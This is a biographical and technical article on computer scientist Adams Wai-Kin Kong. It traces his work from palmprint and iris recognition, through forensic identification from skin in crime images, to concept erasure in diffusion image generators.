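# Adams Wai-Kin Kong: from palmprint recognition to safety research on image generators

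## Education and palmprint recognition in Hong Kong and Waterloo, 2000 to 2007

Adams Wai-Kin Kong is a computer scientist and associate professor in the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, where he directs the Master of Science programme in Artificial Intelligence. His main field is computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. For much of his career he worked on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their bodies, first using the iris and the palm and later the skin visible in crime photographs. Since 2023 he has also co-authored work on how to stop AI image generators from depicting a chosen person or style, and how to mark an image so that the mark survives AI editing. NTU's page *Adams Wai Kin Kong* lists AI safety first among his current interests.

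In 2026, according to Nanyang Technological University, Kong became an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Biometrics, Behavior, and Identity Science* and joined the editors of *The Visual Computer* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The same year he was an area chair, supervising the review of a batch of submissions, at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the vision conferences CVPR and ECCV. NeurIPS named him a Top Area Chair, and CVPR named him an Outstanding Area Chair.

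Kong took his first degree, in mathematics with first-class honours, at Hong Kong Baptist University, according to the author notes in Zhang, Kong and colleagues' *Online Palmprint Identification* (2003). He then moved to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and began publishing with David Zhang, a professor of computing there. His earliest papers in Nanyang Technological University's *Publications and Patents*, from 2000 and 2001, are about correcting for tilt in photographs of the iris and finding the eyelashes that cover part of the eye. His MPhil thesis, *Using texture analysis on biometric technology for personal identification* (2002), applied one approach to the iris, the palm and the ear. The palm gave impressive results, but the ear, by his own account, offered only a middle level of security.

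Kong did his PhD in the department of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Mohamed Kamel was his adviser and Zhang his co-adviser, and they were his main collaborators throughout the period. He finished in 2007 with the thesis *Palmprint Identification Based on Generalization of IrisCode*. Nearly all his palmprint work was based on this idea of generalizing IrisCode.

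### How a palmprint system works

John Daugman developed IrisCode in 1993 to recognise people by the iris. It reduces each photograph to a short string of bits, called a biometric template, and stores that instead of the image. It compares two templates by their Hamming distance, the share of bits that differ. According to Kong's doctoral thesis, IrisCode can make a million comparisons a second on a 3-gigahertz processor, fast enough to search the whole of a large database. By the time of Kong's *Modeling IrisCode and its Variants as Convex Polyhedral Cones* (2013), over 100 million people had enrolled with it.

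Zhang, Kong, Jane You and Michael Wong built a system of this kind for the palm. Forensic work on palmprints needs scans of at least 400 dots per inch, which show the ridges of the skin. The team designed their system for civil and commercial uses and used images at 75 dots per inch, which show lines and texture but not ridges. The user lays a hand on a platform in a half-closed box, where six pegs hold it in position and a ring of light illuminates it evenly for the camera.

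Next, the software has to find the same patch of palm every time. It turns the picture into pure black and white, traces the gap between the index and middle fingers and the gap between the ring and little fingers, and draws the straight line that touches both, which becomes the vertical axis. A perpendicular through the midpoint between the two points of contact fixes the origin, and the software cuts out a patch of fixed size at a set place in these coordinates.

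Over this patch it runs a Gabor filter, which responds to lines or texture of one orientation and scale. Mathematically the filter is a small wave that fades towards its edges:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,e^{2\pi i(ux\cos\theta+uy\sin\theta)}$$

Here σ sets how quickly the wave fades, u is its frequency and θ is its direction. After tuning, the team chose a single filter at 45 degrees with a wavelength of about 11 pixels. They also subtracted the filter's average value so that making a picture uniformly brighter doesn't change the response.

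The response at each point is a complex number, which has a size and an angle, called the phase. The program keeps only the phase because, unlike the size, it does not depend on the contrast of the picture. It stores the phase roughly, in two bits, one for the sign of the real part and one for the sign of the imaginary part. A grid of 32 by 32 points therefore takes 2,048 bits. A mask adds one bit per point to flag places where the camera caught the edge of the platform instead of skin. The whole template, including the mask, takes up 384 bytes.

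To match two templates, the program computes the Hamming distance between them, ignoring the masked points. Alignment is never perfect, so it repeats the comparison with one code shifted by up to two positions in each direction and keeps the lowest of the 25 results. Identical codes score 0, while codes from unrelated palms score somewhat below 0.5, since about half the bits agree by chance. The reported threshold was 0.3425, so the system accepts two codes as the same palm even if some 700 of the 2,048 bits differ.

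For the test, 193 people, mostly students and staff of the university, provided 7,752 images of 386 palms over two visits an average of 69 days apart. Zhang and colleagues compared every image with every other, about 30 million pairs. The system accepted 98% of the genuine pairs and 0.04% of the false ones. Its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, was 0.6%. Identifying one person out of 100 is harder because every registered template adds another chance of a false match. In that test, the system accepted 97% of genuine users at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. Checking a single claimed identity took about 0.6 seconds on a 500-megahertz PC. According to Coursalytics' *Adams Wai Kin Kong*, a profile in a course directory, the design controlled access to a laboratory and a hotel.

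These error rates are probably lower than a working system's would be. Each volunteer gave about ten images per palm per visit, so nearly half of the genuine pairs came from the same visit, whereas a real user registers on one day and returns on another. In his thesis, Kong makes the same criticism of other researchers' tests. He also measured the effect on his own later method, Competitive Code. At a false acceptance rate of one in a million, it wrongly rejected 0.137% of genuine pairs from the same visit and 1.487% of those from different visits.

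### Competitive Code

The 2003 template, which Kong calls PalmCode, had a weakness that is visible when the bits are printed as an image. Codes from different palms all show streaks at 45 degrees, the direction of the single filter, which makes them more alike than they should be. Kong estimated that the distances between different people's codes varied about as much as if each comparison consisted of only about 250 independent coin tosses, although each code has 2,048 bits. When he let two filters with different orientations compete at each point and coded the phase of the stronger one, the estimate rose to about 370. Adding a third and a fourth filter brought no further gain.

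Kong and Zhang (2004), in *Competitive Coding Scheme for Palmprint Verification*, dropped phase and stored the direction of the dominant line at each point. They applied six Gabor filters, at 0, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees, to every point of the grid. Palm lines are darker than the skin around them, so the filter with the most negative response is selected, and its number, from 0 to 5, goes into the code. Higher contrast scales all six responses together, so it cannot change which filter is selected. Kong and Zhang avoided the awkward question of which points lie on a line by treating every point as if it were on one, which also gives all palms codes of equal length.

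Directions wrap around: 150 degrees is as close to 0 as 30 degrees is. Ordinary binary numbers handle this badly, since 3 (011) and 4 (100) are neighbouring directions and yet differ in all three bits. Kong and Zhang therefore chose their own bit patterns, 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100 for directions 0 to 5. With these patterns the number of differing bits always equals the number of 30-degree steps between two directions p and q,

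$$\min(|p-q|,\;6-|p-q|),$$

which is never more than three. Two toy codes of four points each show how the comparison runs:

| Point | First palm | Second palm | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° (000) | 0° (000) | 0 |
| 2 | 30° (001) | 60° (011) | 1 |
| 3 | 90° (111) | 0° (000) | 3 |
| 4 | 150° (100) | 0° (000) | 1 |

Five of the twelve bits differ, a distance of 0.42. Real codes have 1,024 points, and in Kong's thesis the threshold for one false acceptance in a million is 0.400, so two palms this far apart would not count as a match. The pattern 101 does not represent a direction, so it is used to mark points that are not skin, and the template stays at 384 bytes. Comparing bits is also faster than looking up the angles in a table. In one of Kong's timings, the bitwise comparison took 0.7 microseconds and the table lookup took 10.6.

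On the same 7,752 images, Kong and Zhang reported that Competitive Code accepted 98.4% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 3×10⁻⁶%, about 13.5% higher than PalmCode's genuine acceptance at that rate. The false acceptance rate deserves some caution because it represents a single match among just under 30 million false pairs, and one more would have doubled it. Kong's thesis gives a more reliable result. He used 11,074 images of 568 palms, compared images from different visits, and reported 98.5% acceptance at one false match in a million, or about thirty false matches in this test. Competitive Code also beat every other method in his comparison, though all of these came from Zhang and his co-workers. Kong left out other laboratories' methods because they used different kinds of images and his re-implementations might have performed worse than the originals.

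### Twins, break-ins and BioHashing

Accuracy among ordinary volunteers is a poor guide to how well a system rejects someone with an unusual advantage, and in 2006 Kong published on several such cases. One was identical twins, since a system could mistake one twin for the other if genes determine the lines of the palm. In *A Study of Identical Twins' Palmprints For Personal Verification* (2006), Kong, Zhang and Lu tested Competitive Code on twins. The version in Kong's thesis uses 1,028 images from 53 pairs of twins' palms. It also treats each person's left and right hands, one of them mirrored, as additional "twins", because the same genes shape both.

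At a threshold that accepted 97% of genuine users, the false acceptance rate was 4.4×10⁻⁵% for strangers and 0.02% for twins. The rate for twins was about 450 times higher, but this ratio is very rough because 0.02% of the 4,900 twin comparisons is again one pair. To find out what twins share, Kong deleted the points with the strongest lines from the codes, first 100 and eventually 600, and compared the mirrored hands again. The hands became less alike, but even with more than half of the points gone they resembled each other more than strangers' hands did. The strongest 100 points lay along the three main creases, so these creases are at least partly inherited, as are some of the fainter lines. A system that uses only the main creases may not be able to tell twins apart.

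An attacker can also submit made-up codes, without presenting a hand, directly to the part of the system that compares codes, until one is accepted. Kong, Zhang and Kamel analysed this attack in *An analysis of brute-force break-ins of a palmprint authentication system* (2006). According to Kong's thesis, the method uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that a guessed code falls under the threshold, and under this model breaking in by guessing is computationally infeasible. The result does not cover a thief who copies a stored template and so has no need to guess.

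Stolen templates are an especially serious problem for biometrics because, as Jin and Connie (2006) put it in *Remarks on BioHashing based cancelable biometrics in verification system*, biometric characteristics are immutable and their compromise is permanent. BioHashing was one proposed remedy. Each user carries a token, such as a smart card, that holds a random seed. From the seed the system generates a set of random vectors and makes them perpendicular to one another. It takes the dot product of each vector with the numbers that describe the user's face or palm, and writes a 1 if the result exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. If someone steals the code, the user gets a new seed and therefore a new code. The inventors of BioHashing reported an equal error rate of zero for faces, fingerprints and palmprints.

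Kong, Cheung and colleagues (2006), in *An Analysis of BioHashing and Its Variants*, traced the perfect score to the way the inventors had simulated impostors. Every impostor in those tests used his own token, not the victim's. Different seeds produce largely unrelated bits whatever the face, so the experiments mostly measured whether the tokens matched. The result therefore depended on the assumption that no token is ever lost, lent, copied or stolen. Kong and colleagues point out that if this were true, the token would be a perfect password and there would be no need to scan faces.

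They supported the argument with an experiment that used eight pictures each of 50 people from a public face database and a deliberately simple recognition method, principal component analysis. When every impostor had a separate token, the error fell to zero for codes of 100 bits or longer. They then gave the impostors the right token, following the usual assumption in biometrics that an impostor already has a valid user identity. BioHashing now did worse than the same facial features without it, because random vectors do not pick out what distinguishes one person from another.

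The criticism applies to BioHashing's claimed accuracy. Users can still replace a stolen code, which was the method's original purpose, and Kong wanted the same property for palmprints. In his thesis he proposed a version of Competitive Code with randomly chosen filter orientations, so that new random orientations would produce a new template from the same hand. He also hid secret messages in the templates to detect replayed or altered ones, a technique he called template watermarking. In the 2020s he returned to watermarking, this time for images.

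## Identifying people from skin in crime images at NTU, 2007 to 2022

After finishing his PhD in 2007, Kong joined the School of Computer Engineering at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). An early NTU profile lists him as an assistant professor, and he was an associate professor by January 2015, according to the author notes in Nurhudatiana and Kong's *On Criminal Identification in Color Skin Images Using Skin Marks (RPPVSM)*. His palmprint systems had required a willing user to lay a hand on a platform. At NTU he turned to identifying people who do not want to be identified and who appear only in an ordinary photograph.

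In images of child sexual abuse, the offender's face and tattoos are rarely visible, and some offenders blur them on purpose. Masked gunmen and rioters pose the same problem. Nurhudatiana and Kong point out that such pictures often show a bare back, chest, arm or thigh in sharp detail, because the camera is close and even consumer cameras have high resolution. Investigators may already have a suspect and want to know whether the skin is his. If they have no suspect, they need to search a database of prisoners, which is harder, as it is with palmprints.

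### The expert-witness case

Kong's biography states that he served as an expert witness to the US Department of Justice in a child sexual abuse case, but it does not name the case. It was probably *United States v. Pepe*, which went to trial in Los Angeles in May 2008. Nurhudatiana and Kong trace the idea of identifying people by skin marks to this trial, where a pattern of moles on the suspect's left thigh linked him to the evidence images. Kong also had links to the Los Angeles area. His main medical collaborator, Noah Craft, worked there at Harbor-UCLA Medical Center. In 2009, according to Nanyang Technological University, Kong gave a talk in Los Angeles at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which had helped investigate Pepe. This evidence is circumstantial, and the U.S. Attorney's Office mentioned neither Kong nor the skin evidence when it announced the guilty verdict in May 2008.

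An appeals court overturned the conviction ten years later, for reasons unrelated to the photographs. According to Justia's *United States v. Pepe* (2018), the court held that the 2005 version of the law did not apply to US citizens living abroad unless they were travelling at the time of the offence. The Department of Justice retried Pepe on new charges in August 2021, and a trial court sentenced him to 210 years in prison.

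### Veins in colour photographs

Moles can't identify a person if the visible skin has too few of them. *Uncovering Vein Patterns from Color Skin Images for Forensic Analysis* (Tang, Kong and Craft, 2011) instead uses the veins between skin and muscle, which cover most of the body. Commercial vein scanners use near-infrared light because it penetrates the skin more deeply than visible light. In a colour photograph, the veins are usually invisible to the eye, but they slightly affect the colour of the skin above them.

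The method uses a model based on optics and the biology of skin, which predicts the colour a camera will record from physical properties such as the amount of pigment or blood. Tang and colleagues ran this model backwards, working out from the recorded colours the properties that would have produced them. Veins showed up when they mapped these properties across the skin, and they judged the veins to be as clear as in near-infrared images, or clearer. This comparison of how the images look doesn't show how often a search would find the right person.

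Tang and colleagues also wrote that forensic identification by veins had traditionally been impossible because colour images did not show veins. That claim is too strong for hands, where some veins are visible. Siva's *A Handy Way to Solve Crime* describes how Sue Black's group at the University of Dundee used vein patterns to identify suspects from pictures of their hands.

Kong's doctoral student Hengyi Zhang worked with him, Tang and Craft on the follow-up, *Matching vein patterns from color images for forensic investigation* (2012). The 2011 method was sensitive to lighting strength, and a person still had to compare the veins by eye. The new version adjusted for brightness and used the skin colour in each picture to tune the model. It also matched veins automatically, allowing for stretched or bent skin and discarding stray segments. The team tested it on 300 pairs of colour and infrared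 images of 150 people's forearms. They found that it uncovered veins better than the earlier method and could "potentially be used" for automatic identification. The paper won a best student paper award at BTAS, a biometrics conference.

The same group also tried a method that did not use the optical model. *Visualizing Vein Patterns from Color Skin Images based on Image Mapping* (2012), by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, used a neural network to predict a pixel's infrared brightness from its colour. The network was trained on pairs of colour and infrared images taken at the same moment. The version that Nurhudatiana and Kong later used had only five hidden neurons.

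JPEG compression was another obstacle because it saves space by discarding fine detail and leaves block-shaped artefacts in images of skin. Nanyang Technological University's list of Kong's publications includes several papers from 2011 to 2015 on repairing this damage. It also includes studies of leg hair, leg shape and tattoos as other ways to identify someone whose face is out of view.

### Skin marks

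Arfika Nurhudatiana, another of Kong's doctoral students, automated the kind of comparison that featured in the Pepe trial. She and Kong used "relatively permanent pigmented or vascular skin marks", which include moles, age spots and small red growths of blood vessels. To qualify, a mark has to last at least six months, which rules out acne.

The program separates skin from background by colour. It then looks for dark spots in the blue channel of the photograph, because blue light does not penetrate far into skin and marks lie at the surface. Filters of five sizes pick out candidates, and three classifiers separate lasting marks from pores, hairs and pimples. Their training data were 234 marks that dermatologists had labelled on 20 pictures of backs and 628 other spots from the same pictures.

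To compare two backs, the program stretches one pattern until its marks and the outline of the back line up with the other's. It pairs marks that then lie within 30 pixels of each other. If one back has m marks, the other has n, and c of them pair up, the score is

$$\frac{2c}{m+n}.$$

Two backs with 20 and 24 marks, of which 15 pair up, would score 30/44, or 0.68.

Nurhudatiana and Kong tested the system on 1,200 images of the backs of 283 people. The right person came first in 76.79% of searches and was among the first ten in 88.97%. The better of two methods designed for marks on faces put the right person first in 50.13%. When they added 800 artificial patterns to the database to imitate a larger one, the system still put the right person first more than 70% of the time.

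A police search would probably do worse. Everyone the researchers searched for was in the database, but some offenders would not be. The researchers left out images with large tattoos or dense body hair, and they corrected by hand any body outlines the program got wrong. They also photographed most of the Los Angeles volunteers in a single session, a weakness that Kong had criticised in other people's palmprint tests. Police could use a list of ten names that usually includes the offender as a lead, but not as evidence against any one person on it.

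Many of the Asian volunteers had only a few marks, especially on the arms and thighs, so Nurhudatiana and Kong combined marks with veins for these parts of the body and tested the combination on 2,360 images. The table shows the share of searches in which the right person came first.

| Body part | Veins alone | Veins and marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 41.48% | 45.41% |
| Left forearm | 57.32% | 59.83% |
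| Right forearm | 61.60% | 66.00% |
| Left thigh | 30.00% | 33.48% |
| Right thigh | 36.84% | 37.28% |

The paper reports an improvement of 2% to 5%, but the right thigh gained less than half a percentage point. The results for veins alone were also much worse than the clear pictures of 2011 might have suggested. On the thigh, the system ranked the wrong person first about two times in three.

### Does a stored template reveal the iris?

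Alongside his forensic work, Kong kept studying IrisCode, the iris recognition method on which he had based his palmprint templates. India's identity programme alone had used it to enrol about 430 million people by September 2013. An IrisCode template is only 2,048 bits long, which might suggest that a thief could not turn it back into a picture of an eye.

Kong (2012), in *IrisCode decompression based on the dependence between its bit pairs*, proved that the template is in fact a compressed image. The system applies 1,024 Gabor filters to an iris image I, and each filter gives two responses, one from its real part and one from its imaginary part. If all 2,048 responses were known exactly, a weighted sum would give back an approximate image:

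$$I\approx\sum_{j=1}^{1024}\Big(\langle g_{rj},I\rangle\,\varphi_{rj}+\langle g_{ij},I\rangle\,\varphi_{ij}\Big)$$

Here g is the real or imaginary part of a filter, the angle brackets denote its response to the image, and φ is a pattern that anyone who knows the filters can calculate. Like PalmCode, IrisCode keeps only the signs of the responses, so an attacker has to guess their sizes.

Kong estimated the sizes of the filter responses using only pictures of other people's eyes. Neighbouring filters overlap, so their responses are related. For each filter, his program compares the stolen code with the code of each picture, starting with that filter's two bits and working outwards through the filters that overlap it most. It takes the sizes of the responses from the picture whose code matches for the longest unbroken run. Two further steps clean up the result.

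Kong tested this on two public databases containing 713 irises in total. The recovered images produced exactly the same IrisCodes as the originals. He also tested them against eight other iris recognition methods, and in 14 of these tests, close to 100% of them were accepted as matches for their originals at a false acceptance rate of 0.001. Matching a different photograph of the same eye is harder and closer to what an attacker would face. On that test, the recovered images did about as well as real images that had been heavily compressed as JPEGs, at a quality setting of roughly 10.

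A stored template reveals the texture of the iris, though not its overall brightness or contrast. To recover it, an attacker needs an unprotected template and the filter settings. Kong fed image files directly to the software in his tests, so they do not show that a printed copy would fool a camera. His proof also applies to Competitive Code, his own palmprint method. He recommended that operators guard these templates as closely as the original images.

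His 2013 paper on convex polyhedral cones gave a geometric version of the same idea. An attacker can learn from each bit of a template which side of a boundary the image lies on. Together the boundaries enclose a cone, and the line through its centre is a very rough picture of the iris.

Some commercial systems already scrambled their templates. *A Statistical Analysis of IrisCode and Its Security Implications* (Kong, 2015) examined two patented schemes, one that flips a secret selection of the bits and one that shuffles their order. To keep searches fast, an operator can use the same key for every template in the database. But across people's iris codes, some pairs of bits tend to agree and others tend to differ. Flipping one bit of a pair throughout the database turns agreement into disagreement, but the two remain correlated. By comparing these correlations with those in unrelated, unprotected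 iris codes, an attacker can work out which bits the key flipped.

The attack on the flipping scheme recovered 97.0% of the key on average in one database and 99.5% in the other. Shuffling was harder to undo. At a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, more than 40% of the unlocked templates matched their originals, and about 20% did when the attacker's reference images came from a different database. Both attacks need a whole database locked with one key. Kong's simplest remedy was a separate key for each template, but this makes searching the database much slower because the system has to try every key.

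Both papers appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Kong's biography says the journal chose one of his papers as a spotlight paper but doesn't name it.

### The move to neural networks

Kong's palmprint and iris work used filters whose shape he or another designer chose, whereas a convolutional neural network (CNN) learns its filters from examples. His first papers on CNNs, in 2016, were also forensic. One was about detecting tattoos. In another, *Using a CNN ensemble for detecting pornographic and upskirt images*, Yi Huang and Kong combined several networks to recognise explicit pictures, including ones taken secretly under someone's clothing. An upskirt picture may contain no nudity, so a program that only detects large areas of bare skin can miss it.

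Huang later became Kong's doctoral student. In 2018 the two of them and Kwok Yan Lam published a study of adversarial iris images. An adversarial image has been altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network makes an error when processing it. An attacker can use such an image without stealing a template.

Yanzhu Liu, another doctoral student, first worked with Kong on repairing JPEG images for forensic use, then moved to ordinal regression, which means predicting categories that have a natural order, such as mild, moderate and severe. An ordinary classifier ignores this order, so it treats mistaking mild for severe as no worse than mistaking it for moderate. Liu, Kong and Chi Keong Goh worked on learning such categories from small datasets. Their 2016 paper used pairs of examples to get more out of scarce data, since 100 examples make 4,950 pairs. In 2018 they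 presented *A constrained deep neural network for ordinal regression* at CVPR.

Kong explained what his IrisCode results meant for privacy and security, but his biography does not describe his interest in AI safety as growing out of his forensic work. Any link between the 2016 detector and his later work on stopping image generators from producing explicit pictures is an inference from their shared subject. The technical problems are different, since a detector sorts existing pictures, whereas concept erasure changes the program that makes them. Shared co-authors are a clearer connection between the two periods. Huang went on to co-author Kong's papers on protecting watermarks and training images, and Liu co-authored Kong's first papers on diffusion models.

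## Diffusion models and concept erasure with Shilin Lu, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Kong began to publish on image generators. He did much of this work with Shilin Lu, a PhD student at NTU whom he supervises with Yanzhu Liu. Liu, a former student of Kong's, had by then moved to the Institute for Infocomm Research, a public laboratory in Singapore. Lu's homepage lists generative models and AI security as research interests, and the earliest paper in Lu's *Publications*, from 2022, is on detecting forged pictures. Leyang Li, also at NTU, joined them for two papers on concept erasure, which means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen person, object, style or kind of content.

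### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To train one, engineers add known amounts of noise to real pictures and have a neural network predict the noise. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model that the group used, does this on a compressed version of the picture, and a second network then expands the result. The timestep t measures how much noise is left, from 1,000 at the start to 0 for the finished picture. In practice the generator skips most timesteps and takes about 50 steps.

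The early steps set the general layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. A portrait begins as a vague outline that could be anyone and becomes a particular person only after a turning point.

The words of the prompt influence the picture through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, which also reflects the other words in the prompt. Two matrices, W<sub>k</sub> and W<sub>v</sub>, convert each embedding into a "key" and a "value". Each patch of the picture has a "query" of its own, and the better the query q fits a word's key k, the more of that word's value v goes into the patch:

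$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=A\,v$$

Here d is a scaling factor, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weights for one word form a map of the places it affects. For "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat appears.

### TF-ICON

The group's first paper on diffusion models, *TF-ICON* (Lu, Liu and Kong, 2023), was about combining images rather than safety. It presented a way to insert an object from one picture into another so that the styles match. For example, a photographed panda inserted into an oil painting looks painted too. TF-ICON uses the image generator unchanged, whereas other methods retrained it for this task, which somewhat weakened its general abilities.

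The method first runs the diffusion process backwards to find the noise that would have produced each of the two pictures. An ordinary prompt makes this reversal less accurate, and so does an empty one, because it still contains start and end markers. Lu and colleagues used a prompt that carries no information, in which every token is the same and has no position. On 5,000 test photographs, this cut the average reconstruction error from about 0.12 to 0.03, which is as low as Stable Diffusion's compression allows.

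TF-ICON then merges the two noises inside an outline the user draws, and generates a new picture from the result. During the early steps it also inserts attention maps assembled from both originals, so the object keeps its appearance but picks up the style of its surroundings. In a study, 50 participants ranked the output of five methods, and TF-ICON averaged 4.18 out of 5 and the runner-up 3.58. TF-ICON can't show the object from a very different angle than the original photograph does. Editing attention maps and treating early and late steps differently both became central to the group's work on erasure.

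### MACE

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can filter the pictures before users see them, but once the code is public, users can delete the filter. Retraining the model on cleaned-up data takes over 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion and may achieve little. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed editing the trained model instead. The name stands for "mass concept erasure", in contrast to earlier methods, which typically handled fewer than five concepts at once.

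They set three tests for erasure. Efficacy means that the model no longer depicts the named concept, generality means that it doesn't respond to synonyms either, and specificity means that it still depicts unrelated concepts as before. Generality and specificity conflict, because an edit broad enough to catch every synonym can easily damage unrelated concepts.

MACE begins with the words around the target. Since every embedding reflects the whole prompt, the word "photo" in "a photo of an airplane" carries some information about airplanes. Lu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion could still draw a puppy after they had replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt. MACE therefore changes W<sub>k</sub> so that the neighbouring words receive the keys they would have had in a harmless prompt, such as one about the sky:

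$$\min_{W'_k}\;\sum_i\lVert W'_kf_i-W_kg_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W'_kp_j-W_kp_j\rVert^2$$

In this formula f is the embedding of a neighbouring word in the original prompt and g is the embedding of the same word in the harmless one. The embeddings p come from ordinary captions, whose keys should stay the same, and λ sets how much weight they get. This is a least-squares problem, so the best matrix has an exact formula and needs no gradual training:

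$$W'_k=\Big(\sum_i W_kg_if_i^{\mathsf T}+\lambda\sum_j W_kp_jp_j^{\mathsf T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i f_if_i^{\mathsf T}+\lambda\sum_j p_jp_j^{\mathsf T}\Big)^{-1}$$

MACE changes W<sub>v</sub> in the same way.

The second step weakens the target phrase itself. The original model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks the region where the concept appears. Training then lowers the phrase's attention inside that region, so the phrase loses its influence on the picture. MACE does this with a separate low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for each concept. LoRA keeps the original large matrix fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to it. MACE uses the smallest possible size for these, so changing a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 trained numbers instead of a million.

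Early in generation, a portrait of Bill Clinton could still turn into one of Bill Murray, so changes made at that stage would also affect other people named Bill. MACE therefore trains mostly at timesteps between 200 and 400, after the identity has begun to settle. Lu and colleagues say this choice of timesteps helps most when the erased concepts share words with others, and only a little otherwise.

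Finally, MACE combines the LoRAs. Averaging a hundred of them makes them interfere with one another, so MACE computes a single matrix that gives nearly the same output as each concept's own LoRA on prompts about that concept, and as the original model on ordinary captions. This is another least-squares problem with an exact solution.

### What MACE achieved

Lu and colleagues ran their main tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, already an old model in 2024. In the hardest test, they erased 100 celebrities and tried to keep 100 others. They then generated 25 pictures of each person and ran a celebrity-recognition program on them. The program recognised the erased celebrities in 4.31% of pictures, down from 96.48% before the edit, and the retained celebrities in 84.56%, down from 93.88%.

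To combine the two results they used the harmonic mean of the share of erased faces that the program no longer recognised and the share of retained faces that it did:

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.9569}+\frac{1}{0.8456}}=\frac{2}{1.045+1.183}\approx 0.898$$

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A model that could no longer draw anyone recognisable would get 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

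The figure for retained celebrities probably overstates how well MACE preserves celebrities it wasn't told to erase. Lu and colleagues gave it the names of 100 people to protect and then tested it on the same 100, so celebrities on neither the erasure list nor the protected list may have fared worse. *Erasing More Than Intended?*, a 2025 evaluation of erasure methods, found that existing techniques still fell short in preserving the model's quality.

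Celebrities have few synonyms, so Lu and colleagues used ten kinds of object to test whether erasure extended to synonyms. After erasing "airplane", for example, they asked the model for an aircraft, a plane and a jet. On average, an image classifier still recognised the erased object in 8.49% of pictures requested by its name and 10.53% of those requested by a synonym. It recognised the other nine kinds of object in 97.35% of their pictures.

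To remove explicit content, they erased four terms, including "nudity", and ran 4,703 prompts from a public test set. A detector found 111 exposed body parts in the resulting pictures, against 743 for the original model. Stable Diffusion v2.1, whose makers had retrained it on filtered data, produced 586. These totals need careful reading because they include feet, armpits and bellies, and feet alone account for 39 of MACE's 111. Detections of female breasts fell from 266 to 16, but those of male genitalia stayed at 7.

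Lu and colleagues also repeated the celebrity test with parts of the method missing:

| Version | Erased, still recognised | Retained, recognised | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring words only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 0.467 |
| With LoRAs, simple averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% | 0.487 |
| With LoRAs, exact fusion | 18.70% | 61.78% | 0.702 |
| Full method, with chosen timesteps | 4.31% | 84.56% | 0.898 |

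Simple averaging erased nearly all the targets but also ruined images of most of the other celebrities. The exact fusion added about 0.22 to the harmonic mean, and choosing the timesteps added another 0.20. Every version included the first step, so the comparison doesn't show how much that step contributes to the full method. The method in the group's next paper omitted that step and still got a better score.

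### ANT and the problem of replacements

MACE needs a replacement for whatever it erases. For a celebrity, "a person" will do. For the ten objects, Lu and colleagues picked replacements at random from words like "sky", "street" and "forest". In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticised this choice, using their own earlier method as the example. MACE had replaced "cat" with "forest", which worked reasonably well for simple prompts but gave unnatural or incoherent pictures for more complex ones. Non-random choices can have the same problem. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, used "logo" as MACE's replacement for copyrighted concepts, which makes little sense for most pictures of a branded shoe.

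Some older methods need no replacement concept because they push the model away from the erased concept at every step. This can also push it away from realistic pictures. After one such method, ESD-u, was used to erase 100 celebrities, only 47% of the model's pictures of them contained a clearly recognisable face of any kind, compared with 98% after MACE.

Li and colleagues' method, called ANT, pushes the model away only in the later steps. It builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in which the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without. The difference between them, δ(c), points towards what the prompt asks for, and the generator exaggerates it by a factor s. Li and colleagues tried reversing that direction partway through:

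$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,t)+s\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(t-t')\cdot\delta(c)$$

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the noisy picture and ε(z<sub>t</sub>, t) is the prediction without a prompt. The sign is positive until the timestep reaches t′ and negative from then on. When they switched the sign with about 35 of 50 steps left, a prompt for a doctor gave a realistic picture of a fashion model. Switching much earlier spoiled the picture's structure, and switching much later changed only fine details.

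ANT trains this behaviour into the model's weights, so a user can't just turn it off. The model learns to respond to the erased phrase as the original did in the early steps, and to move in the opposite direction in the later ones. Two further terms keep its unprompted predictions from changing in the early and late steps. These constraints are necessary because the same weights handle every timestep, so training on the later steps alone also disturbs the early ones. In the celebrity test, recognition of retained celebrities was 80.94% after training on the later steps alone and 88.07% with the constraints added.

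The full version of ANT still recognisably depicted the erased celebrities in 4.30% of pictures, almost the same as MACE, so its higher harmonic mean of 0.917 comes entirely from better preservation. Li and colleagues kept MACE's separate LoRAs and exact fusion, and changed only how each LoRA is trained. The gain was smaller still on 100 artistic styles. ANT removed the erased styles more thoroughly than MACE but did more damage to the retained ones, and its overall score was 6.18 against MACE's 5.99.

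On explicit content the improvement was much larger, with the detector finding 23 exposed body parts instead of MACE's 111. Most of this seems to come from a separate idea in the paper, which was to train only selected weights. Li and colleagues wrote many prompts with the help of GPT-4 and, for each prompt and random starting point, measured which weights had the strongest effect on the training objective. They then trained only the weights that were among the strongest every time. When they reversed the guidance but trained the whole network, the detector found 295 body parts, and when they picked the weights from a single prompt it found 323, both considerably worse than MACE.

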